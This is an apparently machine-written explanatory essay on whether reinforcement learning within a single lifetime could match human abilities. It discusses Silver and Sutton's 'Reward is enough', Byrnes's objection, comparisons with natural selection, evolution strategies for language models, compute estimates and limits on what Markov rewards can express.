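# Can reinforcement learning within one lifetime solve every problem that humans solve?

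## The claim and its two readings

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to take from a numerical reward, without anyone telling it the right action. Engineers have used it to play board games, control robots and, more recently, improve language models. Some of the field's leading researchers hold that this kind of learning could produce every ability that people have, provided that the learner is good enough and its surroundings are rich enough. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of this view. Critics answer that the claim is trivially true if evolution counts as the learner, because evolution did produce people, and false or unproven if the learner is a single brain or program over a single lifetime. A lifetime here means one unbroken run of experience by one learner, from its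 starting state to its end.

### Learning from reward

An RL problem has two parts, an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function, A_t = α(H_t), that maps the history H_t (everything the agent has observed and done so far) to the action at time t. Such a function is usually called a policy. They count only the part that decides as the agent, so a robot's arm, a squirrel's muscles and every other person or animal belong to the environment.

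The agent's goal is usually the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. A value function is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from each state, or situation. With good estimates, acting well is fairly easy, since the agent can steer towards states of high value. Getting good estimates is hard because a reward may come long after the actions that earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

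Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton described in 1988, tackles the problem by correcting each estimate with the help of the next one. After every step the learner computes

error = reward + discount × value of next state − value of current state

and then shifts the value of the current state by some fraction of the error. Take a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with food worth 10 just beyond C. All values start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and the learner corrects half of each error. On the first run, the steps from A to B and from B to C bring no reward and lead to cells worth 0, so nothing changes. The step from C to the food has an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of C rises to 5. On the second run the step from B to C still brings no reward, but it now leads to a cell worth 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and B rises to 2.25. Cell A changes only on the third run.

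| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After run 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After very many runs | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

So the effect of the food moves back one cell per run, and every estimate is based on another estimate that is still wrong. In a corridor of a hundred cells, this simple version of the method would leave the first cell at 0 until the hundredth run, though faster variants exist. Other RL methods adjust the policy directly instead of learning values, or learn a world model (which predicts what will follow from an action) and use it to plan.

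Most of the knowledge in today's language models came from a source other than reward. In self-supervised learning, a system predicts parts of its incoming data, such as the next word of a text, and the data supply the right answer. In imitation learning, a system reproduces the behaviour of others, and the record of that behaviour supplies the right action. A reward only grades what the agent did, without showing what would have been better, and the agent receives grades only for things it tries.

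A single number conveys little, but Silver and colleagues give two reasons for learning from reward. They argue that prediction alone offers no principle for choosing actions, and that learning from a fixed body of data mostly solves problems whose solutions are already in the data. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Sutton made a related point in 2026 on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He argued that nobody can give a child examples of how to twitch its muscles, so even a child who hears the word "Paris" must work out alone which mouth movements produce it. His point about muscles is fair, but the child in his example does hear the target sound, which conveys much more information than a single number.

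### A hypothesis and a conjecture

*Reward is enough* makes two claims of quite different strength. The first, which Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis, is that perception, language, planning and everything else we count as intelligence can be seen as means by which an agent gets as much reward as possible from its surroundings. Their main illustration is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger down, the squirrel needs perception to pick out good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to hide them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where they are hidden. Because the squirrel's world is complicated, the single goal of satiation calls for all these abilities, and none of them needs a separate goal.

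"Reward is Enough" claims more than the familiar point that a trainer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it. It argues that the abilities associated with intelligence should emerge under many different rewards, even if no one rewards them directly. In one example, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do really well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying technology and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation.

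The second claim is about how such an agent could come to exist. Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise reward would develop general intelligence in a rich enough environment. They argue that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its cumulative reward, any ability that its environment repeatedly demands must eventually appear in its behaviour. This argument depends almost entirely on the agent being able to keep improving. An agent can get stuck with a mediocre habit that no small change improves, or die before the improvement comes. The researchers concede much of this. They offer no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need, and they accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

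The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. Suppose a squirrel inherited its whole caching routine and learned nothing. Its abilities would still serve to reduce its hunger, which fits the hypothesis, but they would be no evidence of what trial and error can achieve.

They offer AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, as evidence for both at once. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, given each its own objective and methods, and then struggled to combine them. AlphaZero had one reward signal, 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it acquired all of these skills in an integrated form. The same method applied to chess produced a different set of skills. This is good evidence that one sparse reward can generate many abilities that nobody specified. It is less clear how far this carries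 over to the natural world. The paper describes Go as a simple environment, and Sutton said in the Sequoia Capital interview that such games are tractable partly because "we know the model", so the program does not have to find out how the pieces move.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, replied within the year in *Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021). He mainly objected that the original paper confuses two processes that both look like reward maximisation. In one, a brain learns during an animal's life from a reward signal that involves dopamine, a chemical messenger. In the other, evolution acts as the learner over many generations and maximises inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how far a genome spreads its copies through the offspring of its bearer and its bearer's relatives.

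If evolution is the learner, he argued, the claim is "entirely trivial", because maximising genetic fitness has already produced perception and language. If the learner is a single brain, he judged the claim mostly false as a description of biology. Brains also learn by predicting their sensory input, they use several reward signals for different subsystems, and they contain genetically fixed brainstem circuits that seem to learn nothing. He illustrated this with a songbird that needs two reward signals at once and a camper whose fright at a spider should not retrain his vision.

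The same ambiguity affects machines. An engineer can use reward in an outer loop, which searches slowly over possible learners and stands in for evolution, or in an inner loop, where the resulting program learns as it runs. Byrnes expects a machine with human-level general intelligence to use an RL algorithm in its inner loop, and he regards such algorithms as very effective. But he claims that the program would also need parts that reward does not directly train.

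The charge is not entirely fair, because Silver and colleagues do separate the two processes in one passage near the end. They suggest there that maximising fitness may explain the baby's brain, and that trial-and-error learning from an internal reward may explain the adult's brain. But the rest of their argument does not use this distinction. At one point they give "hunger or reproduction" as examples of an animal's overall reward, as if these were the same sort of thing. A squirrel feels hunger many times a day and can learn from it. But it never receives a signal of how many grandchildren it will have, so reproductive success can be a reward only for evolution, across generations.

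The objection also has a limit. The many training signals in actual brains show how evolution solved the problem, and perhaps hint at why it did so that way, but they do not show that a machine with a single signal would fail.

Byrnes anticipated the reply that a system with many components and training signals is still RL, only a more sophisticated kind. He said he would accept this but had not got that impression from the paper. The paper supports the reply more than he allowed. Silver and colleagues write that an effective agent may use "additional experiential signals", including predictions of future observations and the sight of other agents at work.

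The reply defends the claim by changing it. Reward is still the only measure of how well the agent is doing, but the agent can now learn from other signals too. This version is much more plausible but less striking, because much of the learning may now come from prediction. It is also hard to say what this version would exclude. The paper counts teachers and libraries among the things that shape a human brain in its lifetime. If an agent may learn by predicting whatever it observes, including the contents of a library, then it differs less from a language model trained on the internet than the title suggests. Either an engineer or evolution also has to select the extra signals and build them into the agent, which brings back the outer loop.

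### What its defenders say now

Silver and Sutton have since restated the view as a forecast. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) predicted agents that would acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. These agents would adapt to their surroundings over months or years, and the data they generated would eventually far exceed the stock of human data. Both men now run companies built on the idea, but the companies promise different things.

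Silver's company is Ineffable Intelligence, a London laboratory. Muvija M reported for Reuters in April 2026 that it had raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Silver's stated aim, quoted in The Decoder, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". He told the chip maker NVIDIA that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of AI, which is to build systems that know what humans already know. The harder problem, he said, is to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves.

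The investors spell out how much this is meant to include. Sequoia Capital's company profile, *Ineffable Intelligence*, describes a "superlearner" that finds all knowledge in its own experience, from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without relying on human data. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, add the words "No pre-training", which rules out the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict human text. Investors' statements are weak evidence that a company's plan will work, but these pages do show how strong a version of the claim now has serious backing. Byrnes's ambiguity also appears in EQT Ventures' *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*. Its argument starts from evolution, with billions of years in which survival was the only feedback and no intelligence existed to imitate, but its conclusion is about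 a single system that learns to move and then rediscovers language, science and mathematics by itself.

Sutton's version is milder in some ways. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning (continual learning). In the Sequoia Capital interview he said that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and Javed did not object to pretraining itself. They object that language models stop learning once people start to use them. Javed also wants the agents to encounter human culture and learn from it as part of their experience. If all goes well, Sutton expects agents that form their own abstractions, plan with them and have "sort of true intelligence", which he considers within reach. He estimates that the skilful use of language makes up 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence. The target is a mind with a trillion parameters (adjustable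 numbers) that runs on 20 watts, which Javed called impossible with current technology but feasible in five to ten years.

Javed said that systems which learn from their own experience could do anything, and later that no single system could ever learn everything, because the world is far larger than any mind in it. The two statements are compatible, because each problem may have some learner that could solve it in one lifetime, even though no learner could solve all of them in one lifetime. The first reading of "every" is the one worth testing, since no human solves every human problem either.

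### Five premises

With evolution set aside, the remaining claim is that RL within one lifetime could solve every problem that humans solve. The strong form of this claim, which is close to the one Ineffable's backers describe, rests on five premises.

1. A reward can express every problem. For anything that people solve, there has to be some number whose maximisation amounts to solving it. Silver and colleagues mention this idea, which the field knows as the reward hypothesis, and keep it apart from their own.
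2. Reward can be the only training signal. This is the premise that Byrnes attacks, and the one that his imagined opponent gives up by admitting other signals.
3. The learner need inherit nothing specific to the problem. It may start with a body and a general learning rule, but not with ready-made knowledge of faces, grammar or predators. Even the 2021 paper does not go this far, since it grants that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn.
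4. One life's experience is enough. For a person that means some decades. For a program it means as long a run as its owners can pay for, and Sutton expects engineers to copy trained robots instead of starting each from scratch, in which case the copy begins with the fruits of another learner's life.
5. Single people, in single lives, solve the problems that we credit to humans. Without this premise, human achievement is no proof that one lifetime suffices. Alfred Lin, one of the hosts of the Sequoia Capital interview, objected that school had handed him 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge, and Javed agreed.

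Each premise also has an easy reading and a hard one, depending on what "can" means. For example, a lock might open only after the right sequence of 20 choices, with ten options each and no sign of progress before then. An agent that tries sequences at random will eventually open it, so trial and error can solve the problem in principle. But there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a full search at a million attempts per second would take about three million years. Blind trial and error cannot solve the problem with feasible time and computing, so an agent that does open the lock must have had some other source of information.

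Silver and colleagues clearly mean the hard reading. They set aside theories of ideal agents that no computer could run, assume an agent with limited memory, and point out that a lion will attack while the agent is still computing its next move. They conjecture that powerful agents will become intelligent "in practice". Evidence about how much experience and computation real learners need therefore bears directly on their conjecture, while a proof that some agent would eventually become intelligent does not support it.

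## How evolution differs from learning within one lifetime

Suppose a species of bird lives among bushes whose red berries make it ill. One percent of the birds hatch with an aversion to red, which their chicks inherit, and the other birds raise 20 percent fewer chicks because they keep falling ill. The ratio of averse birds to the rest then grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 per generation, so averse birds become the majority after about 21 generations. A bird that can learn might acquire the same aversion in one afternoon, by eating a berry and feeling sick.

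A bird that falls ill after eating toxic berries can learn to avoid them much faster than evolution can produce an inherited aversion, but its chicks don't inherit what it learned. They have to fall ill themselves unless they watch and copy other birds. An inherited aversion works even in a chick that has never seen a berry. It also works if the berries are deadly, because the bird doesn't have to survive eating one to learn to avoid them.

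| | Natural selection | Learning within one lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | How common each gene is in a population | The synapses (connections between neurons) of one brain, or the parameters of one program |
| What counts as feedback | How many copies of its genes an organism leaves | A stream of rewards, such as taste, pain and satiation |
| How often | About once per life | Many times a day |
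| Who bears the cost of failure | The carriers of the bad variant, while the population goes on | The learner |
| What survives death | The genes in descendants and relatives | Only what others have copied or learned from the learner |

A person who received one reward per waking minute would collect about ten million in thirty years, roughly one human generation. Selection makes up for some of its slower feedback by acting on every animal in the population at once. A new mutation also starts out in very few animals, so a bad one does the species little harm. A single learner has to experiment on itself, one trial after another.

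Learning within one lifetime can also pursue the wrong goal. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as a slow outer loop that works on the real outcome, and the brain as a fast inner loop that works on a substitute for it. For example, people enjoy sex, which for most of history led to children, but few men would pay their life savings to be sperm donors, even though that would spread their genes. The substitute also goes out of date. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that an animal's fitness depends on what the animals around it do. Those animals change too, so evolution has no fixed reward function to settle on.

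Engineers have combined evolution and learning within one lifetime in a single system. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how DeepMind trained agents to play a capture-the-flag version of the video game Quake. Within each match, the agents learned from points for flags and attacks. After each set of matches, a selection step compared 30 agents by their wins and replaced the weak ones with mutated copies of the better ones. The mutations also changed how much an agent valued each kind of point. The agents would have learned very slowly from wins alone, and if trained only on points, they might have collected many and still lost.

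Selection also happens inside a body, so the border between the two processes is less sharp than the table suggests. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) gives the immune system as an example. The body makes a great variety of defensive cells by recombining pieces of their DNA semi-randomly, and the cells that happen to recognise an invader multiply. An animal can therefore acquire a defence that none of its ancestors had. Several researchers have proposed that something similar happens in the brain, where patterns of neural activity would copy themselves to neighbouring circuits with small variations and the more successful ones would spread. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical. If they exist, they change our picture of how a brain learns, but whatever they produce is still lost when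 the brain dies.

### Is natural selection a kind of RL?

When Byrnes calls the evolutionary reading trivial, he assumes that evolution can count as a learner that maximises reward. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, disputed that assumption in an online exchange with him.

Byrnes cited Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which defines the task of RL as using observed rewards to learn an optimal or nearly optimal policy for an environment. Natural selection fits this definition if the reward is inclusive genetic fitness and the policy is a genome that grows into a body and a brain. Byrnes thought of natural selection as similar to PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, but with a much less efficient way of improving the policy.

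Cannell replied that a definition this broad covers all of optimisation, and that people who work on genetic algorithms do not classify them as RL. In his view, RL always involves a proxy. An engineer writes a reward that approximates what people want, and evolution gave animals pleasure and pain, which approximate fitness. Selection itself has no proxy, because things that replicate well simply become more common.

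Byrnes answered with the example of AlphaZero, which everyone calls an RL system. Its programmers wanted it to win and rewarded it for winning, so the reward was not a proxy for some other goal. Cannell granted that the true goal can serve as the reward in a game, but he found this case uninteresting. He said that with a robot or a self-driving car, much of the difficulty is writing down the right reward.

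Byrnes is right about definitions. One clear case of RL without a proxy refutes the claim that RL always has one, and Cannell's last reply doesn't address this because it is about where RL is hard. But there is a stronger version of Cannell's worry. In RL, a reward arrives and a separate learning rule then changes the policy, whereas natural selection has no step that measures fitness and no rule that acts on the measurement. Abrantes and colleagues write that the fitness function in nature "is not defined anywhere" and emerges from survival and reproduction. An animal that leaves more offspring than its neighbours changes the population directly by doing so. Hamidi and Deacon go further and describe selection as a threshold, survival to reproductive age, with no error signal. This seems too strong, since a bird with ten surviving chicks and a bird with two have both passed the threshold,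 and the first bird's genes will still spread faster.

"Reinforcement learning" can refer to a kind of problem or to a family of methods for solving it. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) treats evolution-style search as another way of solving RL problems, alongside the methods usually called RL. In that sense, evolution solved an RL problem by a method that few programmers would call RL. Byrnes and Cannell did not really disagree about this, and Byrnes himself said that learning within a lifetime is a much more central example of RL than selection is. Whatever we call evolution's method, its success is very weak evidence about what one learner can do in a few decades, because it took a whole biosphere hundreds of millions of years.

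Abrantes and colleagues tested in simulation whether a learner could maximise fitness directly, without the slow loop of evolution. They rewarded each agent for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies in other agents, so a relative counted in proportion to the genes it shared (a half for a sibling, an eighth for a first cousin). In two simple simulated worlds, RL with this reward produced agents that survived and reproduced better than those from a state-of-the-art evolutionary algorithm. The experiment shows that fitness can work as an ordinary reward if someone supplies it. But the simulation has to keep track of every agent's relatives to compute the reward, which Abrantes and colleagues describe as "given by God".

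### One equation for both

In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that when a very simple kind of reinforcement learning proceeds in small steps, it follows, on average, the same equation as a population under selection.

Imagine a learner that chooses among several actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. It takes action i and receives a reward u between 0 and 1. The learner then raises the probability of that action by u × (1 − pᵢ) and shrinks every other probability by the fraction u. (A small constant in front of u makes the steps smaller.) Now consider how pᵢ changes on average. With probability pᵢ the learner picks action i and the probability rises, and otherwise it picks some other action and the probability falls. If uᵢ is the reward for action i, adding up the cases gives

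average change in pᵢ = pᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward over all actions).

The replicator equation, which is the standard model of selection, has the same form:

rate of change of a type's share = share × (its fitness − average fitness).

If a learner chooses equally often between two actions worth 0.8 and 0.2, its average reward is 0.5, and the probability of the better action rises by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15 on average. A population split evenly between types with fitness 0.8 and 0.2 shifts towards the fitter type at the same rate. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes a related parallel between evolution and Bayesian statistics, in which the frequency of a gene variant corresponds to a prior probability and differences in fitness to new evidence.

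The result covers little of what either process does. It describes competition among existing options, but doesn't explain where new genes or ideas come from. It also describes average behavior, which is close to what happens in a large population. But one unlucky learner may try the worse action several times in a row, become more and more inclined to choose it, and never find out that the other was better. Finally, the learner in this model gets one reward for each choice, so it never has to work out which of several choices led to a reward (the credit assignment problem).

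### Credit for actions and credit for whole lives

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years, its managers make millions of decisions about staff, shops and advertising, but they receive only a single bit of information about all of them. Evolution does not need to trace the outcome to any decision. When many businesses try many approaches, the better approaches become more common among the survivors.

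Policy-gradient methods, a large family of RL algorithms, trace the outcome a little further. They estimate how the expected return changes with the policy's parameters, θ, by the formula

policy gradient = E[ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

E stands for an average over many episodes, and R is the return of an episode. ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action taken at step t more likely. If R is measured against a typical return, every action in a good episode becomes a little more likely, and every action in a bad one becomes less likely. The essay borrows an example from Andrej Karpathy, who trained a program to play the video game Pong this way. If the program plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12, all 2,400 decisions in the winning games count as good, including the poor ones, while a good shot in a lost game counts as bad. These labeling errors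 average out over enough games, and Karpathy's program became slightly better than the built-in opponent after roughly 200,000 games.

Evolution strategies leave the actions out of it. The algorithm makes many copies of the policy, adds random noise to the parameters of each, lets every copy play whole episodes, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. Salimans and colleagues write the estimate as

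evolution-strategies gradient = (1/σ) E[ F(θ + σε) ε ],

where ε is a random vector, σ sets the size of the mutations, and F is the total return of the mutated policy. Take a policy with a single parameter and σ = 0.1. A copy with ε = +1 scores 5.2, and a copy with ε = −1 scores 4.8. The average of F × ε is (5.2 − 4.8)/2 = 0.2, and dividing by σ gives 2, so the return rises by about 2 for each unit of the parameter. The algorithm never needed to know what either copy did.

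Salimans and colleagues compare the noise in the two estimates. They assume that both methods explore to a similar extent and that the return depends only weakly on any single action, which they take to be true of any hard RL problem. The variance of each estimate is then roughly the variance of the return times the variance of the factor that multiplies it. For the policy gradient, that factor is a sum with one term per step. If the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so when episodes are ten times as long, the learner needs about ten times as many of them for the same precision. For evolution strategies, the factor is ε/σ, which does not depend on the number of steps. Evolution-style search should therefore become more competitive with policy gradients when episodes are long and actions have lasting effects.

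RL usually handles long episodes with discounting and value functions, which reduce the noise in the estimate but can also bias it. Discounting can undervalue lasting consequences, and the learned value function may be wrong. Where a good value function is easy to learn, evolution strategies lose most of their advantage.

Evolution strategies have their own weakness. Each mutation tests one random direction in a space with as many dimensions as the policy has parameters, so in the general case the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues respond that the number of steps depends instead on how difficult the problem is. For example, giving a model every input twice doubles its parameters but doesn't make its problem harder.

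In their experiments, evolution strategies performed roughly as well as RL. On 51 Atari games, evolution strategies beat the published results of A3C, a leading RL method of the time, on 23 games and did worse on 28. They used about the same amount of computation as A3C, but 1 billion frames of play compared with A3C's 320 million. On simulated robots, evolution strategies needed almost eight times as much experience as the RL method TRPO to teach a two-legged figure to walk, but less than a third as much to teach a swimmer. The researchers also tested the claim about long episodes by letting the Pong agent act on every frame, or only on every second, third or fourth. The learning curves stayed much the same, even though this changes the number of decisions per game by up to a factor of four.

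A short experiment on Pong only modestly supports a claim about very long horizons. The method also needs some mutants to score higher than others. If they all score the same, the estimate contains no information about which way to change the parameters, even if long episodes add little noise. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, evolution strategies scored 0, and the RL methods in the comparison hardly did better.

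For a learner with one life, the extra experience matters more than the computation. Evolution strategies can use hundreds of processors because each mutant plays its own episodes. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes. An animal cannot try thirty versions of its brain at once and keep the average of the best. It has to learn more from each event, which is possible in principle. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* cites PILCO, a method that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a cart in about 10 attempts, while policy gradients can struggle to do so in 10,000. However, its heavy computation has limited it to problems of about that size.

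### Evolution strategies for language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to language models of up to 8 billion parameters that had already finished pretraining. Most researchers had assumed for years that the method could not work on models with billions of parameters. The models were trained on Countdown, a task that requires reaching a target such as 950 from given numbers such as 100, 50, 6 and 3. Each update used only 30 mutants, and each answer got a single score at the end. Evolution strategies beat PPO and GRPO, the two main RL methods for language models, on all seven models tested. For instance, a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 10.0 percent correct to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent under the better RL method.

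Surprisingly, 30 random directions are enough in a space of billions of dimensions. The likely explanation, which Salimans and colleagues gave in 2017, is that the problem has far fewer dimensions than the model. A pretrained model can already do arithmetic and follow instructions, so many small changes to its parameters make it noticeably better or worse at the game.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that pretraining a language model requires large populations. They devised a form of mutation that takes less computation and speeds up the method about a hundredfold on large models. They used it to train a small six-layer language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 mutants per update. The model predicted text slightly better than a model of another design that they had trained by ordinary gradient descent. The tasks differ, so this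 population size is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure of 30, but the gap suggests that Qiu and colleagues needed far fewer mutants because their model was already pretrained.

Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions and with small enough mutations, the evolution-strategies update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters grows. Evolution strategies and gradient descent then follow nearly the same gradient but estimate it differently. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, find that the mutations that need less computation add very little noise in wide networks, about 0.1 percent under a simplified model of a layer 4,096 units wide.

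Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the argument about long horizons most directly in *Agentic ESOpt*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time, rewarding it only for finishing the puzzle, and varied the task's length by blanking out 5, 10 or 15 cells. Of the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, PPO learns a value function, while GRPO compares the reward for each attempt at a puzzle with the average reward across several attempts.

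| Share of puzzles solved (%) | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 63.5 | 31.3 | 10.4 |
| PPO | 90.6 | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO (better of two settings) | 85.4 | 67.7 | 40.6 |
| Evolution strategies | 89.6 | 62.5 | 53.1 |

The order changes as the variance argument predicts, and PPO's collapse on the longest puzzles shows what happens when a value function has too little reward to learn from. But the evidence is thin. There were only 32 test puzzles of each length, so the 12.5-point lead at 15 cells amounts to four puzzles. The lead also depends on gradually shrinking the mutations. Without this refinement, evolution strategies solved 42.7 percent, hardly more than GRPO. Fifteen moves is also a short horizon compared with a working day or a childhood.

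Zheng and colleagues used 32 attempts per update where GRPO used 8, with similar total computation. This was practical because an attempt at Sudoku takes almost no resources. Evolution strategies are simple but need many attempts, and a single lifetime allows few. A larger population also mattered less for a stronger model. On the 15-cell puzzles, doubling the number of mutants from 8 to 16 raised the score of a plain version of the method from 3 to 23 percent, whereas a 9-billion-parameter model ended at 30 percent with either number. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a stronger model has more useful variants close to it, which fits the explanation for the success with 30 mutants.

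Researchers still disagree about whether these gains weaken older skills. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained this way on Countdown got steadily worse at an earlier skill. It also found that their parameters drifted about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO, and attributed the loss to this drift. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that with suitable training settings, parameters can move just as freely while models keep most of their other abilities, and that overfitting to small training sets better explains the earlier result. This is plausible because the first study tracked only one older task. The answer matters for any individual learner, which must live with the loss of a skill, whereas natural selection can eliminate a lineage that has lost an essential one.

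### How much computing each process used

A human brain may perform something like 10¹⁵ operations per second, though this rough guess could be off by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain performs around 10²⁴ operations in the time a person takes to become a competent adult.

The usual estimate of evolution's total computation is about 10⁴¹ operations. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who forecast when powerful AI would arrive by estimating how much computing it would need. The estimate adds up the activity of all the nervous systems that have ever lived. Around 10²¹ small animals, such as nematodes, are alive at any time, and if each nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations per second, together they perform 10²⁵ per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years, this comes to 10⁴¹. Cotra's error margins span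 several orders of magnitude in each direction.

| | Operations (rough) |
| --- | --- |
| One human brain over thirty years | 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4, a language model released in 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ |

Training Grok 4 took about as much computation as the brain performs in 500 human lifetimes. This was the largest figure Epoch AI had published for a single training run as of September 2025, and later runs are probably larger. Even if the brain is a hundred times as fast as assumed, one lifetime involves less computation than this run. But matching evolution would take about 200 trillion such runs.

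Critics object that the evolution figure covers brains but not their environment. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating food, weather, terrain and bodies. A rough calculation offered in reply allots 4 × 10²⁴ operations per second to the environment, less than half of what the brains use. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that gives each 10-by-10-metre square nearly 10¹² operations per second, roughly the power of a good graphics card. This might be enough to simulate the environment for large animals. But if every worm needs its own detailed surroundings, the same total provides only a few thousand operations per second for each worm, and a decent simulation could need ten million times as many. The animals would also have to interact, which makes it harder to split the work among machines, so the simulation might take far too long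 even with enough computers.

Building an intelligent machine might take fewer than 10⁴¹ operations, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence and most of those operations took place in worms. Engineers can search for intelligence directly and copy what they understand of the brains that evolved. On the other hand, 10⁴¹ is not a safe maximum, because observers like us could only arise where evolution had produced intelligence. Our own history may therefore have been unusually quick, and a typical run might take longer.

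If a learner as good as a newborn's brain were available, a large company could easily supply the computing for one human lifetime, so a shortage of computing power does not explain the failures of machines. The comparison does not show how to get such a learner. The figure of 10²⁴ operations starts at birth and leaves out the work of finding the brain's layout, rewards and learning rules. A run with 500 lifetimes' worth of operations also does not contain 500 lifetimes of experience. A program can spend its operations on a bigger model or on going over the same data again, and much of a language model's training consists of predicting text that people wrote.

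## Whether every problem can be stated as a reward

The first of the five premises, that a reward can express every problem, is close to Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that we can treat any goal as an attempt to make the total of one number over time as large as possible on average. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed it in 2004.

This hypothesis is about stating goals, whereas *Reward is enough* is about the abilities an agent needs to pursue them. Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection. If Sutton is right, some number captures what the owners mean by a clean kitchen. Whether a robot needs general intelligence to maximise that number is a separate question.

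The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if he was right, and every goal is a reward, as in Sutton's version of the hypothesis, then solving RL would also solve AI.

### A task that no simple reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. Alice's task can take three forms:

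- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them unranked
- a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), for example "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty".

They consider only Markov rewards, which depend on just the current state and action. For each of the three forms, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do and the state is just the agent's position.

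A smaller case can be worked out by hand. Suppose a care robot gives a patient one of two painkillers, A or B, every morning and every evening. Either drug is fine, but the patient must not get a mixture. The robot sees only whether it is morning or evening, and its choice doesn't affect what it sees next. It has four policies: AA, BB, AB and BA, where the first letter is the morning drug. The value of a policy that gives x in the morning and y in the evening is

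V(xy) = m × r(morning, x) + e × r(evening, y).

Here m and e are the discounted numbers of mornings and evenings. With a discount of 0.9 and a start in the morning, m = 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26 and e = 0.9 + 0.9³ + … ≈ 4.74. Now add up the values of the two policies that stick to one drug:

V(AA) + V(BB) = m × r(morning, A) + e × r(evening, A) + m × r(morning, B) + e × r(evening, B).

V(AA) + V(BB) and V(AB) + V(BA) contain the same four terms, so they are equal whatever the rewards are. If AA and BB were both better than AB and BA, the first sum would be larger. So no reward that depends only on the time of day and the drug can express the task. For instance, a reward of 1 for every dose of A makes AA the best policy but BB the worst.

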